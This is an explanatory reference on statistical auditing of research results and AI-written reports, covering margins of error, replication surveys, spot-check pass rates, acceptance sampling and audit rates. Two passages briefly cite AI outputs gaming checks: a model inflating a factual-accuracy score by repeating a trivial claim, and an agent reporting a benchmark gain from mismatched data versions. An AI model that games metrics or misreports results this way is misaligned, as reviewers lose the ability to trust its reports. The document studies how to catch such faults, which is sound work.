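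The main objection to random audits is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, 53% of randomly selected returns needed a correction of less than $200 or none at all, compared with 37% under pure targeting. Pure targeting also found at least as much tax as any other method, with no random audits after the first two years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that its predictions were noisy enough that it selected many ordinary returns anyway, and warn that this noise might not be enough in a larger population.

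A venue that only wants to catch as many failures as possible this year therefore has a case for checking only flagged results. The case is much weaker if the venue plans to use the same flags next year, because authors may have learned to avoid them by then.

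## Estimating how many results in a collection are wrong

If the venue checks 100 results at random and 18 fail, its estimate for the whole collection is 18%. But a different sample could easily have had 13 failures or 24, so the venue should publish its estimate with a margin of error.

### The margin of error

If *F* of *n* checked results fail, the estimated failure rate is $\hat{p} = F/n$. The usual 95% margin of error is

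$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The first square root estimates how much the rate would vary from sample to sample if the collection were infinite. The second, the *finite-population correction*, accounts for auditors never checking the same result twice. It shrinks as the sample grows, because fewer results remain unchecked, and reaches zero when they check everything. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

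With 18 failures in 100 checks, the margin before the correction is 7.5 percentage points. For a collection of 1,000 results, the correction is 0.95, which reduces the margin to 7.1 points. For a collection of 100,000, the correction is almost exactly 1, so the margin stays at 7.5 points. The table shows the margins for other sample sizes, assuming that 18% of each sample fails.

| Results checked | Margin, collection of 1,000 | Margin, collection of 100,000 |
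|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±14.9 points | ±15.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.1 | ±7.5 |
| 400 | ±2.9 | ±3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | ±2.4 |

With a fixed audit rate, by contrast, precision depends heavily on the size of the collection. Checking one result in ten gives a margin of about 23 points in a collection of 100, 7.1 points in a collection of 1,000 and 0.7 points in a collection of 100,000. Halving the margin takes about four times as many checks when the collection is large. To get within three points, the venue would need about 390 checks for 1,000 results and about 630 for 100,000.

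The correction only applies to questions about these particular 1,000 results. If the venue wants to know how often a certain AI system makes mistakes, or what to expect next year, then the 1,000 results are themselves a sample of what the system or the authors might have produced, and the venue should leave the correction out. Checking all 1,000 would settle the failure rate of the collection exactly, but would still leave a margin of 2.4 points on the rate of the process behind it. (Even that assumes the process stays the same.)

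The formula also assumes that the auditors draw each checked item separately. If they draw 100 papers and check five claims in each, they don't have 500 independent checks, because claims in one paper share data, code and authors. With *m* claims per paper and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of two claims in the same paper, the variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If ρ is 0.5, five claims per paper triple the variance, and the 500 claims are worth about 167 claims from different papers.

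### Few failures, or none

The simple margin doesn't work well when failures are rare. Two failures in 100 checks give 2% plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, a range that goes below zero. No failures give a margin of zero, as if 100 checks had proved the whole collection sound.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every true rate *p* that would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning that $\hat{p}$ and *p* differ by at most $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for *p*, and writing *z* for 1.96, gives

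$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval for two failures in 100 is 0.6% to 7.0%. For 18 failures, the two methods give similar ranges, 11.7% to 26.7% for Wilson and 10.5% to 25.5% for the simple interval without the correction. It is reasonable to use Wilson whenever the sample contains fewer than about ten failures or ten passes.

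For a sample with no failures at all there is a shortcut. If the true failure rate is *p* and the collection is large, *n* random checks will all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

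If a random sample of n results contains no failures, the upper limit on the collection's failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100 checks with no failures, the limit is near 3%, so a collection of 1,000 could still contain up to 28 failures, and a collection of 100,000 nearly 3,000. A venue that wants to show that no more than 1% of its results fail needs about 300 checks with no failures. These figures assume that a check never misses a fault.

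### A sample of papers in *Science*

In February 2011 the journal *Science* began requiring authors to supply the data and code behind a published paper on request. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018) tested the policy on a random sample of 204 papers published after the change. The researchers asked for the materials and tried to reproduce the findings. They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

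Only 24 of the 204 papers (12%) came with their data and code, according to The Scientist's *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*. Another 65 authors shared theirs when the researchers wrote to them, which raised availability to 44%. Some authors refused outright, and many said their code was not fit for other people to use.

The 26% is partly an extrapolation. Stodden (2017) explains in slides on the study, *Enhancing Reproducibility for Computational Methods*, that the researchers judged 56 papers potentially reproducible and tested a random 22 of them. They reproduced all but one, which suggests that about 53 of the 56 are reproducible, or 26% of 204. Stodden divides by 170 papers instead and gets 31%. By the Wilson formula, 21 successes in 22 tests are consistent with a true rate of 78% to 99%, or about 44 to 55 of the 56 papers. The draw of 204 papers adds a margin of about six points.

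The 26% measures how often an outsider could reproduce a *Science* paper from 2011 or 2012 with whatever its authors were willing to share. It is not an error rate, so it doesn't show that the other three quarters of the papers were wrong. The researchers found one paper whose computations did not reproduce, and they never got far enough with most of the others to tell whether theirs did.

The figure is also old. *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, from the publishers' association STM, describes a more recent project in which an automated tool looked for shared data and code in 2,680 *Science* papers from 2021 to 2024. A tool can check far more papers than people can, but finding a shared file is a much shallower check than running it.

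### Recent psychology papers

Transparent Replications picks recent papers at random from leading psychology journals and reruns their studies with new data. *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* covers its first 12 papers. Ten of the 12 studies (83%) completely or mostly replicated. Psychologists it surveyed had predicted 55%.

One paper received no replicability rating and another supplied two studies, so the 12 outcomes come from 11 papers. Dropout was very low, but the sample is tiny. Ten of the 12 studies replicated, which gives a Wilson interval of 55% to 95%. The lower end is almost exactly what the experts predicted. If 55% of such studies replicated, ten or more out of 12 would do so about 4% of the time. The experts were therefore probably too pessimistic, but 12 studies are too few to tell by how much.

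The project also found no case of substantial *p-hacking*, where researchers exploit choices in collecting or analysing data until a result looks statistically significant. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/12, or 25%, but it is a rough approximation for so few checks, and the exact limit is 22%. Transparent Replications takes 40% as a plausible rate for papers from 15 years ago and correctly argues that finding no cases in 12 checks would then be very unlikely (0.6 to the power of 12 is about 0.2%). But a rate of one paper in five would also fit the evidence, and p-hacking doesn't always leave traces that a reviewer can see.

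A study can replicate well even when its paper misdescribes it. The same 12 papers did worse on a different check, which found errors or imprecise descriptions in eight of them and major problems in three. The problems included miscalculated variables and the wrong statistical tests.

### The SCORE programme

The largest recent surveys come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Three papers about it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Two of them estimate how often published findings hold up, one by repeating the analysis on the same data and the other by testing the claim on new data.

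Both studies drew on papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 well-regarded journals in the social and behavioural sciences. Each paper had to report a statistically significant result that supported a claim in its abstract. The organisers aimed for five papers per journal per year, so a journal that published 300 papers a year counted about as much as one that published 30. The rates therefore describe an average journal on the list more than an average paper. They don't cover null results, qualitative research or less prominent journals.

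Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers. Data had been shared for 144 papers (24%), and the team could rebuild a dataset from the original sources for 38 others. Analysts assessed 143 of these 182 papers. Using the same data, they could reproduce 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. Approximate reproduction meant that effects came within 15% of the published values and *p*-values within 0.05.

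The rules lowered the failure count in some cases and raised it in others. Where several teams had tried the same claim, the organisers kept the attempt that came closest to the original. They also counted seven papers as failures because the analysts had started work and found the materials insufficient, though an auditor could just as well have recorded these as "unresolved".

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) drew on a pool of 1,500 eligible papers. Teams started replicating 198 of them with new data and finished 164. About half of the 164 (49.3%, with a 95% interval of 43.8% to 54.7%) produced a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decrease was likely even without bad practice, because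 selecting significant results favours studies that happened to overestimate their effects.

Tyner and colleagues also scored the replications in 12 other ways, such as whether the new effect fell inside a range predicted from the original, or whether both studies together gave a significant result. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure, a spread of 46 percentage points, while the 95% interval for the main measure was only 11 points wide.

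### When sampled papers can't be checked

Each of these surveys lost some of its sample before the final check, and the margin of error doesn't account for this. The extreme cases are easy to calculate by assuming that all the missing papers would fail, or that all would pass.

| Survey | Papers in sample | Papers checked | Passed, of those checked | Possible range for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
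| *Science* papers, 2011–12 | 204 | 56* | 95% | 26–99% |
| Transparent Replications | 12 | 11 | 82% | 75–83% |
| SCORE, same data (Miske and colleagues) | 600 | 143 | 73.5% | 17.5–94% |
| SCORE, new data (Tyner and colleagues) | 1,500 | 164 | 49% | 5–94% |

*Estimated from 22 papers chosen at random among the 56.

The ends of these ranges are implausible. A realistic estimate depends on how much the missing papers are likely to differ from the rest, and there is some evidence on that for SCORE.

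The mix of fields has little effect on the overall reproduction rate. Political science made up 14% of the 600 papers but 29% of those with completed reproductions, and its papers reproduced more often than average. The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues gives separate rates for political science, for economics and for the other four fields combined, though its counts differ from the published ones by a paper or two. Weighting the three rates to match the original 600 papers lowers the overall rate from 72% to 69%.

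What authors shared matters more. In the same manuscript, 88% of papers reproduced at least approximately when the analysts had both data and code, 73% when they had only the data, and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset themselves. Nearly all the missing papers belong at the lower end of this range. If they also reproduced at 38%, the rate for all 600 papers would be about 47%. But many of the failures with rebuilt datasets may have occurred because the analysts guessed wrong about how the original data were prepared. Miske and colleagues treat the two headline figures as measures of different things. About 17.5% is the share of all 600 papers that anyone managed to verify, while the figure above 70% may be closer to the share that report their numbers accurately.

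The new-data survey has a larger gap, but the reason is somewhat less worrying, since most of the 1,336 missing papers never found a team with the time, money and expertise. Reweighting the fields changes the survey's rate by less than a percentage point. Depending on how the 34 unfinished replications would have turned out, the rate among started papers could be anywhere from 41% to 58%. Neither calculation accounts for the expensive studies, which teams were less likely to take on. Tyner and colleagues note that one could argue these are more replicable, less replicable or about the same.

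A larger sample doesn't fix the problem of unresolved results, just as it doesn't fix an incomplete list. It is often better to draw fewer results and try harder to resolve each one. Suppose a venue draws 100 results and resolves 80, of which 14 fail. The other 20 are unresolved, so the failure rate lies between 14% and 34%. The venue could pick ten of the 20 at random and do whatever it takes to resolve them, such as visiting the lab or paying someone to repair the code. If five of the ten fail, an estimated ten of the 20 would fail, and the estimated overall rate becomes 24%.

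Replacing an uncheckable paper with one that has tidy files is a bad idea, because uncheckable papers are still missing from the sample and readers can no longer see that they are. SCORE's organisers replaced papers with no eligible claim, but this is harmless because the organisers never meant to describe those papers.

A venue can also prevent much of the dropout by requiring data sharing. In the SCORE sample, data were available for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing policy and for 66% to 100% in journals that required sharing, depending on the policy. Journals that adopt such rules may differ in other ways, so the policies may not explain the whole gap.

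### What the rate says about one paper

The venue can estimate from its 100 checks that roughly 90 to 230 of the 900 unchecked results would fail, but it can't tell which ones.

Someone who knows only that a result comes from this collection can reasonably give it an 18% chance of failing, but readers nearly always know more. In the earlier example, where a checklist flagged 200 results, half of the flagged results and a tenth of the others would fail. The 18% average is therefore too low for the flagged results and too high for the others. The gap between groups is even wider in the SCORE manuscript, where about 12% of papers with data and code failed to reproduce, compared with 62% of those with rebuilt datasets.

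Two very different collections can also have the same error rate. Every lab might get about one result in five wrong, or a few labs might get everything wrong while the rest are careful. A sample of 100 results from 100 different labs will look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditors would have to check several results from each of a number of labs.

Splitting the sample into groups helps, but each group is smaller, so its margin of error is wider. Education had the highest replication rate of the six fields in the new-data survey, at 63%. But it had only 13 papers, and its Wilson interval, about 37% to 83%, includes the rates of all the other fields. The fields differ more clearly in data sharing. In the same-data survey, authors shared data for only two of the 69 education papers (an interval of 0.8% to 10.0%), compared with 46 of the 85 in political science. These rates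 describe whole fields, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular education paper shares its data would need to check that paper.

A single replication may not settle whether a paper's result is correct. The new study can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in some way that nobody recognised as important. It can also succeed by repeating a flaw in the original design. In a survey of many papers, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so an estimate for 164 papers can be informative even though the verdict on any one of them is still open to dispute.

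## Judging one report after checking some of its claims

A company about to act on a report may have time to check only some of its claims. If those are all sound, the company still has to decide how far to trust the rest.

### The chance that a flawed report passes

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random. The report *passes* if all five are sound. To work out the chance of that, take the false claims one at a time. The first is among the 35 unchecked claims with probability 35/40. If it is, 34 of the other 39 claims are also unchecked, so the second escapes with probability 34/39:

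$$\frac{35}{40} \times \frac{34}{39} = 0.763.$$

The flawed report passes 76% of the time. In general, let a report have *m* claims, *f* of them false, and let the reviewer check *b*. There are $\binom{m}{b}$ equally likely sets of *b* claims, and $\binom{m-f}{b}$ of them contain only sound claims. The chance that the flawed report passes is therefore

$$q = \frac{\binom{m-f}{b}}{\binom{m}{b}}.$$

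When false claims are rare, *q* is close to $(1 - b/m)^f$. *vVote* (2014), which describes a voting system, applies this approximation to spot checks on ballots. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a 10% sample will include at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but will include a lone bad item only 10% of the time.

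### The predictive value of a pass

The reader of a report that passed wants to know how likely it is to contain no false claims at all. This probability, the *predictive value of a pass*, is different from *q* and depends partly on how likely the report was to be sound before anyone checked it.

Imagine 200 reports of 40 claims each. Half contain no false claims and half contain two. After five checks on each, all 100 sound reports pass, and so do about 76 of the flawed ones. Of the 176 that pass, 100 are sound, or 57%. Five clean checks have raised the probability from 50% to 57%. If *g* is the probability that the report was sound beforehand (the *prior*), Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

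$$\text{predictive value of a pass} = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,q}.$$

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply this measure to AI-generated documents and work out when a pass justifies accepting one. If accepting a sound report gains *V* and accepting a flawed one loses *L*, the predictive value must be at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). At 57%, accepting is justified only if the loss is at most about 1.3 times the gain. If the loss is four times the gain, the predictive value must be at least 80%, which for this report means checking 20 claims instead of five.

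### Padding a report with true claims

An author can make a flawed report more likely to pass by adding true claims and leaving the false ones in place. A report with ten claims, two of them false, has a 22% chance of passing five checks. Adding 30 true claims raises that chance to 76%, because most of the checks then fall on the added claims. The table assumes two false claims in a flawed report and a prior of 50%.

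| Claims in the report | Flawed report passes five checks | Predictive value after five checks | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

The number of checks needed is proportional to the number of claims in the report. With even prior odds, a predictive value of 80% requires *q* to be at most 0.25. Setting $(1-b/m)^2$ equal to 0.25 gives *b* = *m*/2, so the reviewer has to check half the claims. If a flawed report contains only one false claim instead of two, the share rises to three quarters.

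Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on artificial reports assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two benchmarks of factual claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. Sound reports contained only supported claims, while flawed reports included a few that the evidence contradicted or was insufficient to support. For each setting, they built 1,000 reports of each kind and simulated 20 audits of every report, treating the labels as the verdicts of a perfect checker.

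With two bad FEVEROUS claims in each flawed report and five checks per report, lengthening the reports from 10 to 80 claims raised the pass rate of flawed reports from 0.220 to 0.880. The predictive value fell from 0.820 to 0.532. The overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, so a venue that watched only its pass rate would have thought quality was improving. The figures for FEVER were almost identical.

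These results confirm little beyond the arithmetic. Because the labels were known and the draws were random, the wording of the claims couldn't affect the outcome. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they didn't test reports written by language models or checks made by people. The warning about length therefore applies to real reports only if the number of false claims stays small as the reports get longer.

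### Do errors grow with length?

When Bańka and Chudziak made 20% of the claims in every flawed report false, whatever its length, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. Each check of a flawed report then had about a one-in-five chance of finding a false claim.

Ordinary AI-written reports may be closer to this second case. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research, found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that screens start-ups for a British investment fund. Two reviewers examined 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found that the sources fully supported 84% of them. A report's length has little effect on how often five checks miss every false claim. If 15% of the claims are false, this happens 42% of the time in a report of 40 claims and 43% of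 the time in one of 80.

An unsupported citation is often a minor fault, and false claims that could change a decision may be much rarer than unsupported citations. An author can also deliberately raise the proportion of correct claims by padding the report with trivial ones. *Core* (2024) showed that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score on an automatic measure of accuracy by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. A reviewer can apply the same rule when listing the claims to sample from.

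### The same problem in factories

Engineers in the Bell telephone system worked on this problem in the 1920s. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes how to decide whether to accept a batch of parts, called a *lot*, after inspecting a random sample. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects, and otherwise inspects every remaining part. This method became known as *acceptance sampling*. If the set number is zero, the formula for *q* above gives the chance that a bad lot passes.

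They called this chance the *consumer's risk*. They recognised that a buyer would prefer a limit on the share of *delivered* lots that are bad, but that share also depends on how many bad lots the producer submits. They thought relying on that number could be misleading, since the producer's performance might change. So they limited the consumer's risk, to 10% in their charts, and used no prior for how many submitted lots are bad.

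The chance that a bad lot passes is easy to confuse with the chance that an accepted lot is bad. If nine in ten submitted lots are bad, and the check passes 10% of the bad lots and all of the good ones, nearly half of the accepted lots will be bad. Health surveys that borrowed lot sampling to classify districts ran into this confusion. In *Bayes-LQAS*, Olives and Pagano (2010) trace an error in a published paper to it and show how to add prior information to the method.

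Factories can often tolerate a few defects, which reduces the inspection they need. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give an example with lots of 1,000 pieces and a tolerance of 3%. To hold the consumer's risk at 10%, an inspector can check 75 pieces and allow no defects, or check 170 and allow two. If production normally runs at 0.45% defective, the smaller sample leads to more inspection overall, because it sends 29% of ordinary lots to full inspection, compared with 4% for the larger one. On average, the inspector checks 340 pieces per lot with the smaller sample and 205 with the larger. A venue that can tolerate small errors could save work in the same way, by letting a report pass with one or two. A reader who can't tolerate any false claim can't do this, and Dodge and Romig prescribed full inspection where every piece must conform.

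Before these methods spread, many factories inspected a fixed percentage of each lot. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* shows that the chance of accepting a lot then depends heavily on its size. If 4% of pieces are defective, an inspector who checks 10% of each lot and rejects it if any checked piece is defective will accept 81% of lots of 50 but less than 2% of lots of 1,000. A fixed percentage is wrong for a factory because the number of defects grows with the lot, but it is roughly right for a report padded with true claims, where the number of false claims stays the same.

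### What a pass implies about the unchecked claims

In the calculations so far, every report is either sound or flawed, so five clean checks are evidence about which kind the reader has. If errors instead occur independently, with the same probability for every claim in every report, clean checks give no information about the unchecked claims.

Suppose each claim in a 40-claim report independently has a 2% chance of being false. The report then has a 45% chance of containing no false claims. After five clean checks that chance rises to 49%, but only because five claims are no longer in doubt. The other 35 are each as likely to be false as before. Now suppose instead that one report in ten has eight false claims and the rest have none, which gives the same 2% average. Five clean checks then raise the chance that the report has no false claims from 90% to 97%, and the expected share of false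 claims among the unchecked ones drops from 2% to about 0.75%.

Critics of acceptance sampling have made the same argument about factories. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995) recounts how the statistician W. Edwards Deming used a 1943 theorem by Alexander Mood to show that defects in a sample can be independent of defects in the rest of the lot. In an example from *Statistical Quality Control*, lots of 50 pieces average 4% defective, and an inspector checks five pieces from each lot. The inspector rejects 18.5% of the lots, but the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective, and all of that improvement comes from the five checked pieces in each accepted lot.

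AI-written reports probably fall between these extremes, since some errors have a common source, such as a bug in shared code, and others are isolated mistakes. Clustering within a report also matters if the reviewer checks whole passages. Suppose the 40 claims come in eight paragraphs of five, and both false claims are in the same paragraph. A reviewer who checks one random paragraph misses both 87.5% of the time, compared with 76% for a reviewer who checks five claims picked at random from the whole report.

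### Imperfect checks and uncertain priors

Reviewers sometimes miss a false claim even when they check it. If they catch 80% of the false claims they check, the flawed 40-claim report passes five checks 81% of the time instead of 76%, and the predictive value falls from 57% to 55%. The drop is small because most of the risk comes from the claims nobody checked. Missed errors matter more in larger audits. A reviewer who checks all 40 claims but misses each false one half the time will pass the flawed report 25% of the time. The predictive value is then 80%, about the same as for 20 perfect checks.

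False alarms make a sound report more likely to be rejected as the number of checks grows. If a check wrongly fails 5% of sound claims, a report with no errors passes all of its checks 77% of the time when there are five, but only 13% of the time when there are 40. The reviewer should therefore recheck any claim that appears to fail before rejecting the report.

When the sample is small, the prior matters more than either kind of error. Five clean checks on the 40-claim report raise a 10% prior to only 13%, and a 90% prior to 92%. Even odds may be too high a prior for AI-written work, since 14 of the 20 reports that Tang and colleagues studied needed at least one correction. If the prior is instead 30%, the share that needed none, a pass would raise the probability for the 40-claim report to 36%. When the prior is very low, even an accurate checker can accept more incorrect conclusions than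 correct ones. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), 1% of proposed conclusions are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones, so only 48% of the conclusions it accepts are correct.

A prior meant to be neutral, which treats every possible number of false claims from none to all *m* as equally likely, doesn't solve the problem. After *b* clean checks, it gives a probability of (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) that no claims are false, which is 15% for five checks out of 40. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) applied this prior to an international standard meant to hold the consumer's risk to about 10%. When 50 items from a lot of 90 were checked and no defects were found, the chance that the remaining 40 included a defect was 44%.

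A venue can get a better prior by fully auditing a random sample of similar reports. Without such an audit, it could publish *q* for a stated number of false claims and let readers apply their own priors.

### Checking fewer claims that matter more

The formula counts a wrong date in a footnote the same as a wrong headline result. A decision usually depends on only some of the claims, so a reviewer can gain a lot by checking those first. Suppose the conclusion of the 40-claim report depends on eight claims, and a flawed report has two false claims among them. Five random checks within the eight would miss both false claims only 11% of the time, so a pass would raise the chance that the report is sound from 50% to 90%. Checking all eight would show whether any are false, if the checks are accurate. Factory inspectors follow a similar principle. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards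 agency NIST, quotes Dodge in 1942 on varying the amount of inspection with the importance of what is inspected.

The reviewer has to identify the important claims correctly, though, and a claim can affect a conclusion indirectly. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) simulates a system in which applicants claim priority for places. One shortcut is to check only the claims behind the provisional winners' places. The paper tested 12,500 potentially pivotal claims that this shortcut would skip, making each one false in turn. The final assignment changed in 37 cases (0.3%), affecting 4.2 students on average. This suggests the shortcut misses little in admissions, but the rate depends on how admissions work, and a false unchecked claim could be more likely to change a scientific conclusion.

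Disagreement between automated judges may also show which claims to check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted. Claims that a second judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen ones. The experts found only five errors in all, so the size of the gap is uncertain. None of the wrong claims was invented, but one gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

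Limiting the number of claims in a report also helps. Suppose a flawed report would have two false claims and the reviewer has time to check five. A cap of ten claims then keeps the predictive value above 80% if sound and flawed reports are equally likely beforehand. Authors could get around the cap by packing several statements into one sentence or moving them to an appendix, so it has to cover everything the report relies on.

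A venue could go further and require authors to name one main claim, which the auditor would check in full. Padding would no longer help, because the auditor wouldn't be choosing among the added claims. The main claim should be the one in the title or abstract, and the venue should accept or rank the report on that claim alone. Otherwise an author could name a safe claim and impress readers with the rest. Even one claim may take a long time to check, since a claim that a new method beats an old one depends on the data, the code and whether the two methods were compared fairly.

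## How the audit rate changes the match between scores and true quality

A venue that finds a wrong score can replace it with the right one, so auditing should also improve its ranking of results. The improvement depends on the audit rate and on how noisy the unaudited scores are. You et al. published a formula for it in January 2026, but the formula overestimates the improvement from audits that check a few results fully and the rest not at all.

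### The model and its formula

In the model, an audited result gets a score equal to its true quality, *T*. An unaudited result gets *T* + Δ, where Δ is an error that averages zero and is independent of *T*. The audit rate depends on the venue's capacity:

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{B}{R\,C}\right),$$

where *B* is the time available for checking, *R* is the number of claims and *C* is the cost of settling one claim. If we treat each result in the example as one claim, a venue with 2,000 hours for 1,000 results at 20 hours each can audit 10% of them. If submissions double, it can audit 5%.

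To calculate *C*, You et al. divide the time a check takes by the decisiveness of its evidence, a number between 0 and 1. A two-hour simulation with a decisiveness of 0.1 therefore counts the same as a conclusive 20-hour check. Better tools can lower *C*. *FactReview* (2026) reports that, in a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used a claim-checking tool found more problems in 74.1% less time. If full audits became that much faster, the venue's audit rate would rise from 10% to about 39%, though reviewing a paper usually involves less than a full audit.

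*Truth-coupling* is the correlation between reported scores and true quality. It is 1 if the scores track true quality perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation to it. It depends on the *noise-to-signal ratio*,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

which compares the spread of the errors with the spread of true quality. When *r* = 1, results differ as much through error as through quality.

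You and colleagues write the score as a weighted average of an audited and an unaudited score:

$$S = aT + (1-a)(T+\Delta) = T + (1-a)\Delta.$$

Because Δ is independent of *T*, the covariance of *S* and *T* is just Var(*T*), and the variance of *S* is Var(*T*)[1 + (1 − *a*)²*r*]. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\text{truth-coupling} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-a)^2\,r}}.$$

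With *r* = 1 and no audits, truth-coupling is 0.707. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen results is the better one 75% of the time. At a truth-coupling of 0.9, this rises to 86%.

### Full audits of some results

This *averaging formula* gives every result a blend of the two kinds of score, as if each had received a tenth of an audit. In their text, You et al. describe a different process, in which reviewers verify a submission with probability *a* and otherwise judge it by appearances. In the example, that process would remove all the error from the 100 verified results and leave the error in the other 900 unchanged.

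The formula for that case is this reference's own derivation and doesn't appear in their paper. Let *A* be 1 if the venue audits a result and 0 if it doesn't, with the choice made at random. Then

$$S = T + (1-A)\Delta.$$

The covariance of *S* and *T* is still Var(*T*). Since 1 − *A* is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, and its average is 1 − *a*. With errors that average zero, the remaining error has variance

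$$E\left[(1-A)^2\Delta^2\right] = (1-a)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

so that

$$\text{truth-coupling} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-a)\,r}}.$$

The only difference from the averaging formula is that 1 − *a* is no longer squared. The table compares it with this *sampling formula*.

| Audit rate | *r* = 0.25, averaging | *r* = 0.25, sampling | *r* = 1, averaging | *r* = 1, sampling | *r* = 4, averaging | *r* = 4, sampling |
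|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.456 |
| 10% | 0.912 | 0.904 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.466 |
| 25% | 0.936 | 0.918 | 0.800 | 0.756 | 0.555 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| 75% | 0.992 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.845 |

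Shrinking every error by 10% removes 19% of the error variance, but eliminating one error in ten removes only 10%. The averaging formula therefore makes auditing look about twice as effective as it is at low audit rates. When *r* = 1, reaching a truth-coupling of 0.9 requires auditing 52% of results by the averaging formula and 77% by the sampling formula. Auditing 5% of results raises truth-coupling only from 0.707 to 0.716 by the sampling formula.

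The broader conclusion of You et al. holds under both formulas, since rarer checks and noisier scores always weaken the match. But a venue that can check only a tenth of its results gains more from making its scores less noisy than from adding audits. With *r* = 1 and a 10% audit rate, doubling the rate raises truth-coupling from 0.725 to 0.745, while halving *r* instead raises it to 0.830.

### Partial checks of every result

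The averaging formula would be right for a venue that checks every result briefly, if each check removes the same share *h* of whatever error is there. Replace *a* with *h* and the formula holds. These brief checks beat full audits of a share *a* of the results when

$$(1-h)^2 < 1-a.$$

If the venue has time to fully audit 10% of submissions, brief checks of all submissions need to remove only a little over 5% of each error to do as well.

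Few real checks work this way, though. Tracing numbers to files corrects some errors completely and misses others, such as the consistent fabrications in Dong's study. If a brief check detects an error with probability *d*, regardless of the error's size, and the venue fully corrects every error detected, a fraction 1 − *d* of the error variance remains. Brief checks then beat full audits of 10% of the results only if they find more than 10% of the errors.

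When a quick check does find the fault, it can save a lot of computing time. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both numbers are real, but they come from different versions of the test data. Comparing the recorded versions exposes this in about three seconds, while rerunning the method would take about 40 minutes of computing and might not reveal the mismatch.

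The best way to allocate checks also depends on how errors are distributed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) simulates comparisons between AI models across many types of prompt. When the models differed on only a few types, screening all types briefly and then concentrating on the promising ones worked better. When small differences were spread across all types, dividing the budget evenly worked better, because screening used up part of it. By the same reasoning, a venue should check everything briefly when most of its scores are slightly off, and do a quick screen followed by deep checks when a few are badly wrong.

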